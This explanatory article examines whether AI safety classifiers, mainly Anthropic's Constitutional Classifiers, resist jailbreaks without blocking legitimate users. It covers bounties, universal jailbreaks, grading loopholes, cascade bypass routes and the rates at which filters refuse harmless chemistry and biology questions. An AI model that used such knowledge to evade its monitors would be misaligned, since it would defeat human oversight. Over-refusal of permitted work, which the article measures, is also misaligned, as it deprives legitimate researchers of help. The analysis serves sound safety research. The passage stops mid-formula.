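# Can safety filters on language models resist jailbreaks without making the models less helpful?

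## What an output restriction does and the two mistakes it can make

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request. The companies that run the best-known models, such as Anthropic with Claude and OpenAI with ChatGPT, limit what the models write. The limits are tightest mainly for cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An output restriction is any mechanism meant to keep a model from delivering certain content, whether a separate filter or the model's own training.

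A restriction can fail by letting harmful content through, often because someone has worked to get past it, or by turning away a person who had a good reason to ask. Much of the knowledge in these fields is dual use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a post about the company's Claude Fable 5 model, gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people against. People have measured whether a developer can stop more attackers without turning away more legitimate users such as vaccine researchers, though most of the measurements come from developers testing their own products.

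### Where a restriction can sit

The earliest place to restrict a model's outputs is in training, where developers show it many examples of requests it should decline until declining becomes part of how it answers. OpenAI writes that it trained its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing credentials. After training, the developer has no separate setting to make these refusals more or less strict.

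The other restrictions are programs that run around the model. Most of them are safety classifiers: models that score a request, an answer or both for harm, and trigger a block when the score passes a threshold. A classifier on the request can act before the main model has written a word. But it has to guess what the answer would have been. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, blame that guess for much over-refusal, the declining of legitimate requests. Plenty of alarming-looking requests would have drawn a harmless answer anyway, sometimes a warning or a refusal from the model itself, and a request filter blocks them all the same. (Li and Zhan studied models that take pictures as well as text, and they were arguing for a rival design of their own.)

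A classifier on the answer has more information to work with. But chat products show text while the model is still writing it, and waiting to check the finished answer would delay users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first system of this kind, which avoids the delay by scoring the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word). Each score estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful, given the text so far. If a score passes the threshold, the system stops the answer.

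Some answers look harmful only when read with the request that produced them. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic's paper on the successor system, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore used one classifier that scores the answer together with the request. It took about 50% more computation to run than the older pair of separate checks. To reduce this, they added a first classifier that needs much less computation, passes suspicious chats on to the second, and refuses nothing itself. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time, but the user never notices it.

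Review can also happen after the model has answered. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes offline monitors that read stored conversations. These monitors can be larger and more accurate because they don't have to keep up with a live chat, but they cannot stop an answer that has already been sent. They help find jailbreaks that got through and measure how often the live filters make each kind of mistake.

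Developers stack these layers. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this strategy defence in depth and describes safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. Stacking helps against attackers because each layer can catch what another missed. But when any single layer can block, each new layer also adds false positives, which are legitimate requests or answers that the filter blocks.

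### Jailbreaks, and why one kind matters most

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to produce content that its safeguards are meant to stop. Many jailbreaks have trivial effects, such as getting a chatbot to write one rude paragraph or state a chemical fact found in any library. Anthropic says its weapons filters are not meant to block single, commonly available facts.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Testers set different thresholds for "most". *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests by the research organisation FAR.AI, counts a jailbreak as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

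Sharma and colleagues explain that jailbreaks that work across many questions are the most worrying because of what an amateur would need to make a weapon. An amateur cannot tell a correct instruction from a wrong one, so the answers have to be reliable. Making a weapon takes many steps, each requiring more than general knowledge, so the jailbreak has to keep working from one question to the next. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) expects such a person to need dozens of queries over weeks or months.

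Suppose a filter stops 95% of harmful requests and its misses are random. A person who needs thirty answers would get one or two of them by asking for each once. With a universal jailbreak, the same person would get nearly all thirty. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, fifty attempts at one question would succeed at least once about 92% of the time. An attack success rate (the share of attack attempts that yield an answer graded as harmful) is therefore not very informative unless we know how often the attacker may try and whether a success carries over to the next question.

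The argument depends on the premise that serious misuse requires lengthy guidance. Anthropic concedes that its protection is weaker where a little help would be enough, and that it is unsure how likely such cases are. If they turn out to be common, a filter built against universal jailbreaks is designed for the wrong threat.

Outside testers have found universal jailbreaks in many models, but the effort required varies widely. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his team's work at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies reported that the team had broken every model it tried. The time needed rose from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. He attributed the increase more to targeted investment by the companies than to models getting smarter. The increase was uneven even within a single model, where biological misuse took around five hours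 to unlock and other harmful categories took about ten minutes.

Timm and colleagues tried 1,000 random combinations of known techniques on each model in July 2026. They found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an estimated $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an estimated $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, even after adding 500 combinations picked by an experienced attacker. The attacks were fixed in advance, so finding none shows resistance only to cheap attacks that don't adjust to the model's replies. These figures also don't count the harmless requests that the more resistant models refused.

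### From a score to a block

A classifier gives each chat $x$ a score $s(x)$. The developer picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system blocks the chat when $s(x) > \tau$. That leaves four possible outcomes: a harmful chat blocked (a true positive, TP), a harmful chat missed (a false negative, FN), a harmless chat blocked (a false positive, FP) and a harmless chat let through (a true negative, TN). Two rates summarise them:

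$$\text{true-positive rate} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad\qquad \text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP + TN}$$

The true-positive rate is the share of harmful chats that the filter blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless chats it blocks. Lowering the threshold $\tau$ raises both rates or leaves one unchanged. If some harmless chats score higher than some harmful ones, no value of $\tau$ classifies every chat correctly.

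Flagging fewer harmless prompts can mean missing many more attacks. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested several detectors on four small open models against twelve families of published jailbreaks. One detector was a linear probe, a classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations and takes very little compute. On Llama-2, it caught 70.5% of attack prompts, averaged over the families, when the threshold was set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, and 36.3% when it was set to flag 1%. Another detector, MTK, caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and 100% at a rate of 7.6%.

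To set a threshold, developers usually score a sample of harmless chats and choose $\tau$ so that only a tolerated share of them scores above it. Sharma and colleagues, who had two classifiers, tried combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while staying under several caps on false positives. One cap allowed at most half a percentage point of extra false positives on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

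A threshold set this way is reliable only if the sample resembles the prompts the filter will see in use. Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on a curated set of tidy instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, which are messier, it flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model. A false-positive rate is therefore nearly useless without a description of the prompts used to measure it.

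Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake only by increasing the other. A better classifier separates the scores of harmful and harmless chats more widely, so the developer can catch more harmful chats at the same false-positive rate, block fewer harmless chats while catching just as many harmful ones, or improve both somewhat. Sharma and colleagues found that the share of harmful chats caught at a fixed false-positive rate generally rose with classifier size and the amount of training data.

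In practice developers do both at once, which makes their announcements hard to interpret. In July 2026 Anthropic explained that its classifiers sometimes miss harmful content, so it deliberately sets them to flag some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A developer can also change which requests are allowed. When Anthropic reported 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives for Fable 5.1, it added that part of the drop came from now allowing users to search for software vulnerabilities. That part is not evidence that the classifier improved, because the rule changed.

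If a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner send the same words, a classifier that scores only the words must give both the same score, no matter how much it is improved. Telling them apart requires information about who is asking, and collecting that information has drawbacks.

### One day of traffic

Take a service that handles a million harmless chats and 100 harmful ones in a day, with a filter that catches 95% of the harmful ones. Five harmful chats get through. What happens to everyone else depends on the false-positive rate:

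| False-positive rate | Harmless chats blocked | Harmful chats blocked | Share of blocks that hit a harmful chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.38% | 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 95 | 16% |

Researchers often compare detectors at the setting in the top row, but no large chat service could use it. Even in the bottom row, five out of six blocked chats are harmless, because harmless chats outnumber harmful ones ten thousand to one.

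The two lower rates come from Anthropic's own measurements, and neither is strictly a false-positive rate. The 0.38% is the rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on Claude.ai traffic. The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the filter in Cunningham and colleagues flagged, rightly or wrongly. If the bottom row treated 0.05% as the share of all chats blocked, it would have about 500 blocks, 95 of them correct and about 405 of them harmless chats. The 100 harmful chats and the constant 95% catch rate are assumptions for the example.

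An average false-positive rate can also be misleading, because a rate that is tiny across all users can still leave one profession barely able to use the product. Sharma and colleagues noted that the rise in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions. The problem was more severe for Fable 5, which Anthropic described in August 2026 as not yet usable for professional biology research because requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still set off the filter.

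### The costs to users

The drawback developers report most often is that filters block legitimate requests. Some developers reduce the harm with a fallback, sending flagged requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. The user then gets an answer, though it may be a worse one.

Apart from these two mistakes, a restriction can also make answers to permitted requests worse. A filter that only blocks answers doesn't change the ones it lets through. Retraining changes the model itself, so it may alter answers nobody wanted to restrict. Li and Zhan assume that fine-tuning for safety makes a model less useful in general, while a separate filter does not. This is more a premise of their paper than a finding, but it is a useful guide for testing. Counting false positives captures most of the damage a pure filter does to answers, but testers of a retrained model also have to check the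 quality of the answers it still gives.

Filters also take computing power and time. Anthropic's first published system increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%, and checking a request can delay the first word of the reply.

Less obviously, safety monitoring can also reduce privacy. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company, from 9 June 2026, to keep prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, even for business customers whose arrangements had previously ruled out any storage. The stated reason is that some attacks can be detected only by comparing many requests, which requires storing them. In September, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without retention while it built a system that stores the data under the customer's own control.

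Developers also restrict access according to who the user is. Anthropic offers some models, including Claude Mythos 5, only to approved partners. OpenAI warns on its *Cyber Safety* page that its system may occasionally flag legitimate activity, and invites people doing high-risk security work to verify their identity. For biology, it takes applications from researchers at approved organisations. These schemes provide information about the user that a text classifier lacks, and they may well be the best way to handle dual use, but they leave a capable student with no institution behind her subject to the full filter.

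### Three meanings of "no trade-off"

People who say that a safeguard involves no trade-off can mean different things. The mildest claim is that any loss of helpfulness is too small to notice. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of its first system, says that the 0.38% rise in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That rise amounts to 19 conversations. It could be noise, but it could equally be real, in which case a system handling a million chats a day would refuse 3,800 more of them.

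Cunningham and colleagues make a stronger claim, that their final system beats their version of the previous generation on both counts. Serious vulnerabilities found per thousand attack attempts fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051, and refusals on production traffic fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. This is real progress, and what one would expect from a better classifier, but the comparison covers only these two systems.

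When a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful chats overlap, catching more of the harmful ones eventually means blocking more of the harmless ones. The strongest claim, that more robustness never makes a model less helpful, is therefore false for such a classifier. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, whether added robustness came with more refusals depends on which earlier system the final one is compared with. Their intermediate system, which had two stages but no linear probe, refused only 0.036% of traffic and had a vulnerability rate of 0.0088. The final system refused more traffic than that and had a lower vulnerability rate, although the lower rate rests on a single discovered flaw.

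## Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers (2025)

The abstract of Sharma and colleagues' January 2025 paper reports two results that come from different filters. Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on a model guarded by one filter without finding a universal jailbreak, but that filter refused almost half of everything users sent. Another filter, built by the same method, raised refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

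### From written rules to training data

The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English that name the kinds of content to block and allow. The version for chemical weapons forbids content about acquiring, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. It permits school chemistry, common medicines and the chemistry of cooking. It also permits harmful topics such as counterfeiting money and running phishing scams, because this filter is meant to block only chemical weapons content. Those other topics are left to the model's own training.

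Anthropic then used a "helpful-only" model, trained to help but never to refuse, to write the training examples, since an ordinary Claude would decline to write the harmful ones. This model wrote requests for each category and then harmful and harmless answers to them, and a second model screened out accidental refusals. In the next step, augmentation, the team produced many variants of each example with the same meaning. They translated and paraphrased the examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise the content in any form.

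For the prototype, the team also used automated red teaming, in which a language model tries to break a system to find its weaknesses. Training on every attack that seemed to work produced classifiers that refused too much. The team therefore kept only attacks whose answers addressed the original harmful question, and balanced them with a similar number of innocent questions about dangerous subjects, such as whether international law bans chemical weapons. These additions made up less than 2% of the training data. The later version left them out because the innocent questions were so close to the forbidden categories that they made the training data less clear.

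The last ingredient is a pool of harmless text, which Anthropic collected from contractors instead of taking it from users' chats.

The permitted list, meant to reduce over-refusal, also made the classifiers harder to jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues trained one set of classifiers with examples generated from the list and another with only the fixed pool of harmless text. Including the examples improved robustness by more than 40%, probably because classifiers trained on them give harmless chats lower scores, which leaves room for a stricter threshold.

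### How the two classifiers work

The input classifier is a language model prompted with a template that contains the user's whole request and a question about whether it is harmful. Its score is the probability it gives to the answer "harmful". It also learns to block requests designed to make the reply unreadable to the second classifier, which receives only the reply.

The output classifier is a language model with a small extra layer that produces a number $z$ after every token. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns that number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each training text has a single label, $y = 1$ if the whole text is harmful and $y = 0$ if it is not. For a text of $T$ tokens, written $t_{1:T}$, training tries to make this loss as small as possible:

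$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The sum on the right trains the classifier to detect harm. At each position $T'$, the classifier uses only the first $T'$ tokens to estimate the probability $p$ that the full text will be harmful. The binary cross-entropy, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, is $-\log p$ for a harmful text and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so confident mistakes produce a large loss. For a harmless text, the loss is 0.69 if the classifier gives a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.99. Since the label for the whole text applies at every position, recognising early where an answer is heading lowers the loss. The first term, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$, is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. It keeps the network close to what it has already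 learned about language, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly.

That leaves the choice of $p$. Taking the score at each position on its own gives stable training, but it doesn't match how the filter works in use. Suppose a harmless answer gets scores of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. Two of the three scores are fine, but the filter has already stopped the answer at the second token and can't take that back. The highest score so far describes the situation better. Training on the highest score alone is unstable, though, because only one position in the text then drives the learning. Sharma and colleagues blended the two:

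$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma\big(z(t_{1:T'})\big) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma\big(z(t_{1:\tau})\big)$$

The weight $\omega$ starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training.

Checking answers as they appear reduced accuracy. In the team's comparison, the input classifier's design also did better on outputs, but the team kept the token-by-token design for outputs because it made live checking simpler. A filter of this kind can also stop an answer too late. The team took 10,000 answers to attacks and cut each blocked answer at the point where the output classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model judged the visible part already harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attacks.

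### The prototype against human attackers

Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. *Model safety bug bounty* offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. About 800 people applied and 405 were invited. Sharma and colleagues counted 183 active participants, defined as those who sent at least 15 requests and triggered the classifiers at least three times.

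Nobody recorded participants' hours directly, so the team estimated them from usage logs. It divided the logs into short intervals, counted each interval in which a person sent a request, and chose the interval length that best matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in the abstract is a cautious figure from the low end of that range, but the team acknowledges that people may have overstated their hours in the survey.

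The attackers had ten questions about CBRN weapons and a description of the system's design. They could see the model's replies, and for most of the programme they could resubmit once after learning which of their answers had passed. Payment rose with the number of questions answered, and Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

They submitted 113 reports. The analysis left out 28, mostly because they were not applicable or addressed the wrong subject. No report contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions at that level. No report matched an unguarded model's full detail on more than five questions, and no individual did so on more than six, even with all their reports combined. The hardest question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than thirty.

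One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a mistake in the surrounding software, which could keep sending up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count this as a failure of the classifiers. That is fair when judging the classifiers alone, but the text would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

The prototype resisted jailbreaks, but it also refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Very few people go there to ask about weapons, so nearly all of those refusals must have affected legitimate users. The team says that it put robustness first and that the refusal rate was impractically high. A filter that refused everything would also have passed the bounty test. The result is therefore good evidence that classifiers can withstand skilled attackers for a long time, but only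 weak evidence that they can do so at a refusal rate users would tolerate.

Sharma and colleagues also tried to estimate how much harm the classifiers would prevent. They modeled a weapons project as a series of steps that must all succeed, and assumed that a full answer gives a 95% chance of completing a step and an answer with half the detail gives 50%. Based on their best attacker, they assumed full answers 60% of the time and partial ones 40% of the time, which lowers the average chance per step from 95% to 77%. The gap compounds over fifty steps, and they estimated a median reduction of around 100,000-fold in the chance of finishing the project.

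They call the model illustrative, and that number depends heavily on allowing only one try per step. If the person could make two independent attempts at each step, the chance of completing it would be about 94.7% with the filter and 99.75% without it. Over fifty steps, the filter would then make success only about thirteen times less likely, which is still useful but much weaker than the original claim.

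### What counted as an answer

All of these results depend on a method the team calls rubric grading. For each question, the team had a language model extract the key phrases from five of the helpful-only model's answers and group them by topic. Merging the five lists produced one rubric. A grader, also a language model, then counted how many of the rubric's topics an attacker's answer touched, and a single matching phrase was enough for a topic to count. "Half the detail" means roughly half as many topics as an unguarded model would mention. In one example, the rubric had twelve topics and the unguarded model covered 9.2 of them on average, so an attacker needed five to pass.

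Rubric grading is quick and works across languages, but it measures how much an answer's content overlaps with the rubric, not how useful the answer is. Sharma and colleagues found that the strongest reports in the bounty mostly exploited the grading. Some answers earned points by being long. Others described general laboratory technique, which shared vocabulary with the rubric but left out the details that the harmful task required. When the team read high-scoring answers by hand, they judged many to be much less useful than an unguarded model's, so the bounty had counted some answers as partial successes when they were not.

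Other features of the test understate what attackers could extract instead. Attackers earned their money at half the detail and had no reason to continue, so their answers don't show the most they could have obtained. Because the rubric comes from a model's typical answers, a correct answer that took an unusual route could also score badly. The team accepts that the grading probably scored some answers too high and others too low.

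For its later automated tests, the team lowered the pass mark to about a quarter of the unguarded model's usual coverage, with a minimum of two topics. It also added a final check in which a language model had to confirm that the answer addressed the original question. Attack success rates from the bounty and the automated tests therefore measure different things, even though the paper calls both rubric grading.

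### The later version

The version with the low refusal rate had a narrower task, because its constitution covered only chemical weapons. The team built its classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet behind the prototype, and used them to guard a newer release of Sonnet. The team also used a much longer list of permitted content, added training data and recalibrated the thresholds.

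For the paper, the team tested this version with automatically generated attacks, not human attackers. The attacks combined known techniques, from the literature and the team's own red teaming, and applied them to ten questions about chemical weapons. The team kept only the attacks that worked on a helpful-only model. Of these, 5,681 used techniques absent from the augmentation step and served as a held-out test. Claude blocked 14% of them with its ordinary training alone and more than 95% with the classifiers added. No single technique got answers to all ten questions.

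No plausible grading error could account for the whole improvement from 14% to 95%. It is less certain how well the filters would stop a determined person, who could change an attack after a refusal, because the attacks in this test were fixed. "Held out" also means only that the attacks weren't in the training data. The team used its jailbreak dataset to choose the thresholds, and the paper doesn't specify whether the team excluded the 5,681 attacks when it did so.

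The 0.38-point rise in refusals comes from 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, so it is a good guide to the effect on the average user. The 23.7% increase in computation is only an estimate, based on prices. The team applied Anthropic's published price per token for each model to the average length of requests and answers in 1,000 real exchanges. It also assumed that the classifier reads each finished answer once, which is more efficient than reading it token by token, as in live use.

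### Chemistry questions

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues ran the later version of the classifiers on chemistry questions from two standard tests for language models. It wrongly blocked 1.50% of the chemistry questions from MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which has graduate-level questions.

At that rate, the filter would block about one in four of a chemist's advanced questions. Exam questions are not a sample of what chemists ask, so the actual rate for chemists could be lower or higher. The team also tested 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat. Claude itself refused 3.6% of them and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, nearly doubling the overall refusal rate.

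Sharma and colleagues think the GPQA figure mostly reflects classifiers that don't understand enough chemistry, and they expect larger ones to do better. When they held robustness constant and made the classifiers larger, false positives on both sets of questions generally fell. But they held robustness at 20%, far below what a working filter needs, and a filter with a higher catch rate has to separate harder cases. The trend is encouraging, though it is still unknown how much of the 26% larger classifiers would remove at a useful level of robustness.

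### The version nobody attacked

A classifier built between the prototype and the chemical-weapons version comes closest to connecting the two halves of the evidence. It used the improved training method with the prototype's broader CBRN rules, and its false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

| | Prototype | Intermediate version | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | CBRN weapons | CBRN weapons | Chemical weapons only |
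| Classifiers built from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Cost on Claude.ai traffic | About 44% refused | About 1.74% false positives | 0.38 points more refusals |
| Attacks | 183 people, about 4,720 hours | Replay of prompts written against the prototype | 5,681 automated attacks |

The paper's robustness figures come from replaying a random tenth of the prompts from the bounty. A helpful-only model with no protection gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. The team attributes this surprisingly low rate to attackers often altering their questions so much that even an unprotected model no longer gave the harmful answer. The rate fell to 14% with ordinary safety training, 2% with the prototype's input classifier, and 0.5% with both of the prototype's classifiers. It was lower still with the intermediate version.

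Anthropic cut the refusal rate from 44% to 1.74%, possibly without weakening protection against jailbreaks, but the test favored the new filter because it replayed old attacks. Bounty participants had developed those attacks against the prototype, dropping or adjusting ideas according to what it blocked. The new filter has different weaknesses, which nobody had looked for, and Sharma and colleagues warn that the results may therefore not be fully representative.

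The 0.38 percentage-point increase in refusals reported in the abstract is probably low partly because that version's rules cover less. The team says the two improved versions share a method but differ in their rules, and the intermediate version, which has broader rules, had a refusal rate several times higher. This comparison is rough because the two rates are defined slightly differently.

Later summaries make it harder to see that these results came from separate systems. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which introduces the successor system, attributes the drop in successful jailbreaks, the 0.38% increase in refusals and the 23.7% increase in compute all to "the first generation", along with the result of a contest in which people attacked the filter.

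### A week in public

That contest was a public demonstration that ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. An automated grader showed players whether they had passed. After two days, Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to clear all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

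Nearly 14,000 people took part in the challenge. Anthropic based its analysis on the 339 who passed at least one level, who together spent about 3,700 hours and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. In a 9 February post reported by the technology news site The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, said that someone had passed every level but that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak. By 13 February, Anthropic had reviewed the entries and concluded that one of the four had found a universal jailbreak. It judged a second participant's entry borderline because that participant had to supply parts of an answer and make substantial changes for some of the questions. The four shared $55,000.

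In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that each of the four had needed at least 33 hours to break the filter, and 50 on average. Even people who already had seven answers needed at least three more hours of active work for the eighth. A motivated person with a free week or two could put in that much time.

Anthropic reasonably points out that the contest was easier than a real attack in two ways. Players learned at once from the grader whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a weapon would have to find out in a laboratory. The company also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have spotted persistent attackers and fixed the weaknesses they found. The grader refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and about 10% on the fourth question, but Anthropic calculated that fixing this would have changed the outcome for only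 0.26% of submissions.

Anthropic also argued that the successful jailbreaks had made the model's answers worse. On the sixth question, for example, passing answers averaged 6.0, while an unguarded model's scored 9.6. The report describes the unguarded scores as consistently much higher, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored higher, at 4.8 against 4.4. As Anthropic notes, players moved on as soon as they passed, so scores may be low partly because players had little interest in raising them.

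The demonstration didn't measure how much the classifiers reduced the model's helpfulness to users. Anthropic's account gives no refusal rate for the classifiers in the contest and doesn't identify them as the ones behind the 0.38% figure. The safeguards report adds that the classifiers Anthropic later deployed were smaller, had a lower target for false positives, and might therefore be less robust than the contest suggested.

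### The 2025 bounty and a retraining test

Before releasing its next models, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of the updated classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). That round closed on 18 May, and the participants moved on to Claude Opus 4 a few days later. According to the safeguards report, bounty participants and other red teamers found several methods that could extract forbidden information, mostly in badly degraded form, and the company had a remedy for each. Anthropic didn't publish how many people took part or how many hours they spent, which makes this round hard to compare with the first.

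The report contains one small experiment that measured both attack success and false positives before and after the same change. Anthropic took about 16,000 prompts from the earlier red teaming and split them by date. It had a language model write variations on the older half, retrained a classifier on them, and tested it on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, while the false positive rate on GPQA's biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

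A developer worried about weapons would probably accept that tradeoff for a twentyfold drop in successful attacks, but a biologist who already finds the filter blocking one in six hard questions might not. According to Anthropic, the retrained classifier had begun to block more general biology. Anthropic expected that adding harmless examples of advanced biology to the training data would undo much of the damage, but it did not report testing this.

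## Constitutional Classifiers++ (2026)

Anthropic's next filter kept the 2025 method of training on synthetic conversations, but it changed the classifiers' inputs and what happens when one of them flags something. Cunningham and colleagues, who presented the design at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, built it in steps. At each step, they had people attack the system and measured how much real traffic it flagged. They therefore had figures for both attack resistance and refusals on the same filters, which the 2025 work lacked.

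### Reading the request and the answer together

The older design checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could split the harmful meaning between them and make each look harmless on its own. Constitutional Classifiers++ uses what it calls an "exchange classifier", which is meant to prevent this by reading both together. It still scores the answer as the model writes it.

Human attackers found fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts against the new classifier. Refusals on real traffic also fell by about half, from 0.073% to 0.038%. Both numbers may have improved because a classifier that sees the request can catch answers that disguise their subject and clear innocent answers that look suspicious out of context.

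### A first stage that only escalates

The exchange classifier's extra computing was the reason for adding a cheap first stage that passes suspicious exchanges on, an arrangement called a cascade. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, had already written down what such a system costs:

$$C = C_1 + f \cdot C_2$$

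Here $C_1$ is the computation needed to run the first-stage classifier on every exchange, $C_2$ is the computation needed to run the second-stage classifier on every exchange, and $f$ is the share of harmless exchanges that the first stage passes to the second. Harmful exchanges are too rare to affect the total. Suppose the first classifier adds 0.1% to the main model's computation and the second would add 25% if it ran on every exchange. If 5.5% of exchanges go to the second stage, the cascade adds about 1.5%.

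The first stage can have a low threshold because it refuses nothing itself and only sends the queries it flags to the next stage. In the final system, it sent on about 5.5% of traffic, roughly 110 times as much as the whole system ultimately flagged.

On a fixed set of test prompts, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade can do slightly better than its more compute-intensive second classifier alone. They think this is because the two classifiers make different mistakes. Their cascade blocked a prompt only if both classifiers flagged it, so adding the first stage could only remove blocks that the second would have made alone. At a low first-stage threshold, it removed many more false positives than correct blocks. A developer can keep the lower refusal rate or lower the second classifier's threshold to catch more attacks.

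Constitutional Classifiers++ also warns that a cascade may give attackers a new route, because anyone who can reliably get a low score from the first classifier never faces the second, which uses more computing. The paper's own test used attacks that people had written against other classifiers, so it couldn't measure how hard it is to get past the cascade's first classifier. The later bounty is better evidence because participants attacked the whole cascade. There, a two-stage system had almost the same vulnerability rate as the exchange classifier and needed less than a fifth of the computing.

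### A probe on the model's own activations

Both stages of that system were external classifiers, meaning separate language models that process the text again from scratch. The final system replaced the first stage with a linear probe. As the guarded model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, the activations, which it needs anyway to write its answer. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

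$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$ from all the layers, joined end to end, $W$ holds the weights, and $b$ is a constant. The result $z_t$ is a logit, so 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of harm, and negative values mean the exchange is probably harmless. The probe worked best when it used every layer, letting through about 1.4% of recorded attacks.

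The probe adds very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small external classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. In practice, the server also has to move the activations and wait for the score. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports the resulting delay for a small probe that the company Reflection AI built for its own model, Beam. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a processor with the model, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Running the probe on a dedicated processor reduced the loss of output speed to 0.6%, but added the cost of that processor.

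A single odd token can produce a high logit in a perfectly innocent answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of $M = 16$ tokens:

$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1} z_{t-k}$$

If fifteen tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 8, that one token alone would give a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average logit is −3.25, which gives a probability of about 4%. Harmful text should keep scoring high for many tokens in a row, so its average should stay high. Much longer windows made the probe worse. In live use, the team switched to an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into a running value, so the server stores one number per conversation instead of sixteen.

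The training labels caused a different difficulty, because each one covers a whole exchange. Take two conversations with the same innocent opening, one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary loss penalises a low score on that opening in one conversation and a high score in the other, so the probe drifts towards 50% on text that is entirely harmless. The team's answer was to weight each position by how harmful the probe currently thinks it is:

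$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=M}^{T} w_t \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\eta)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T} \exp(\bar z_{t'}/\eta)}$$

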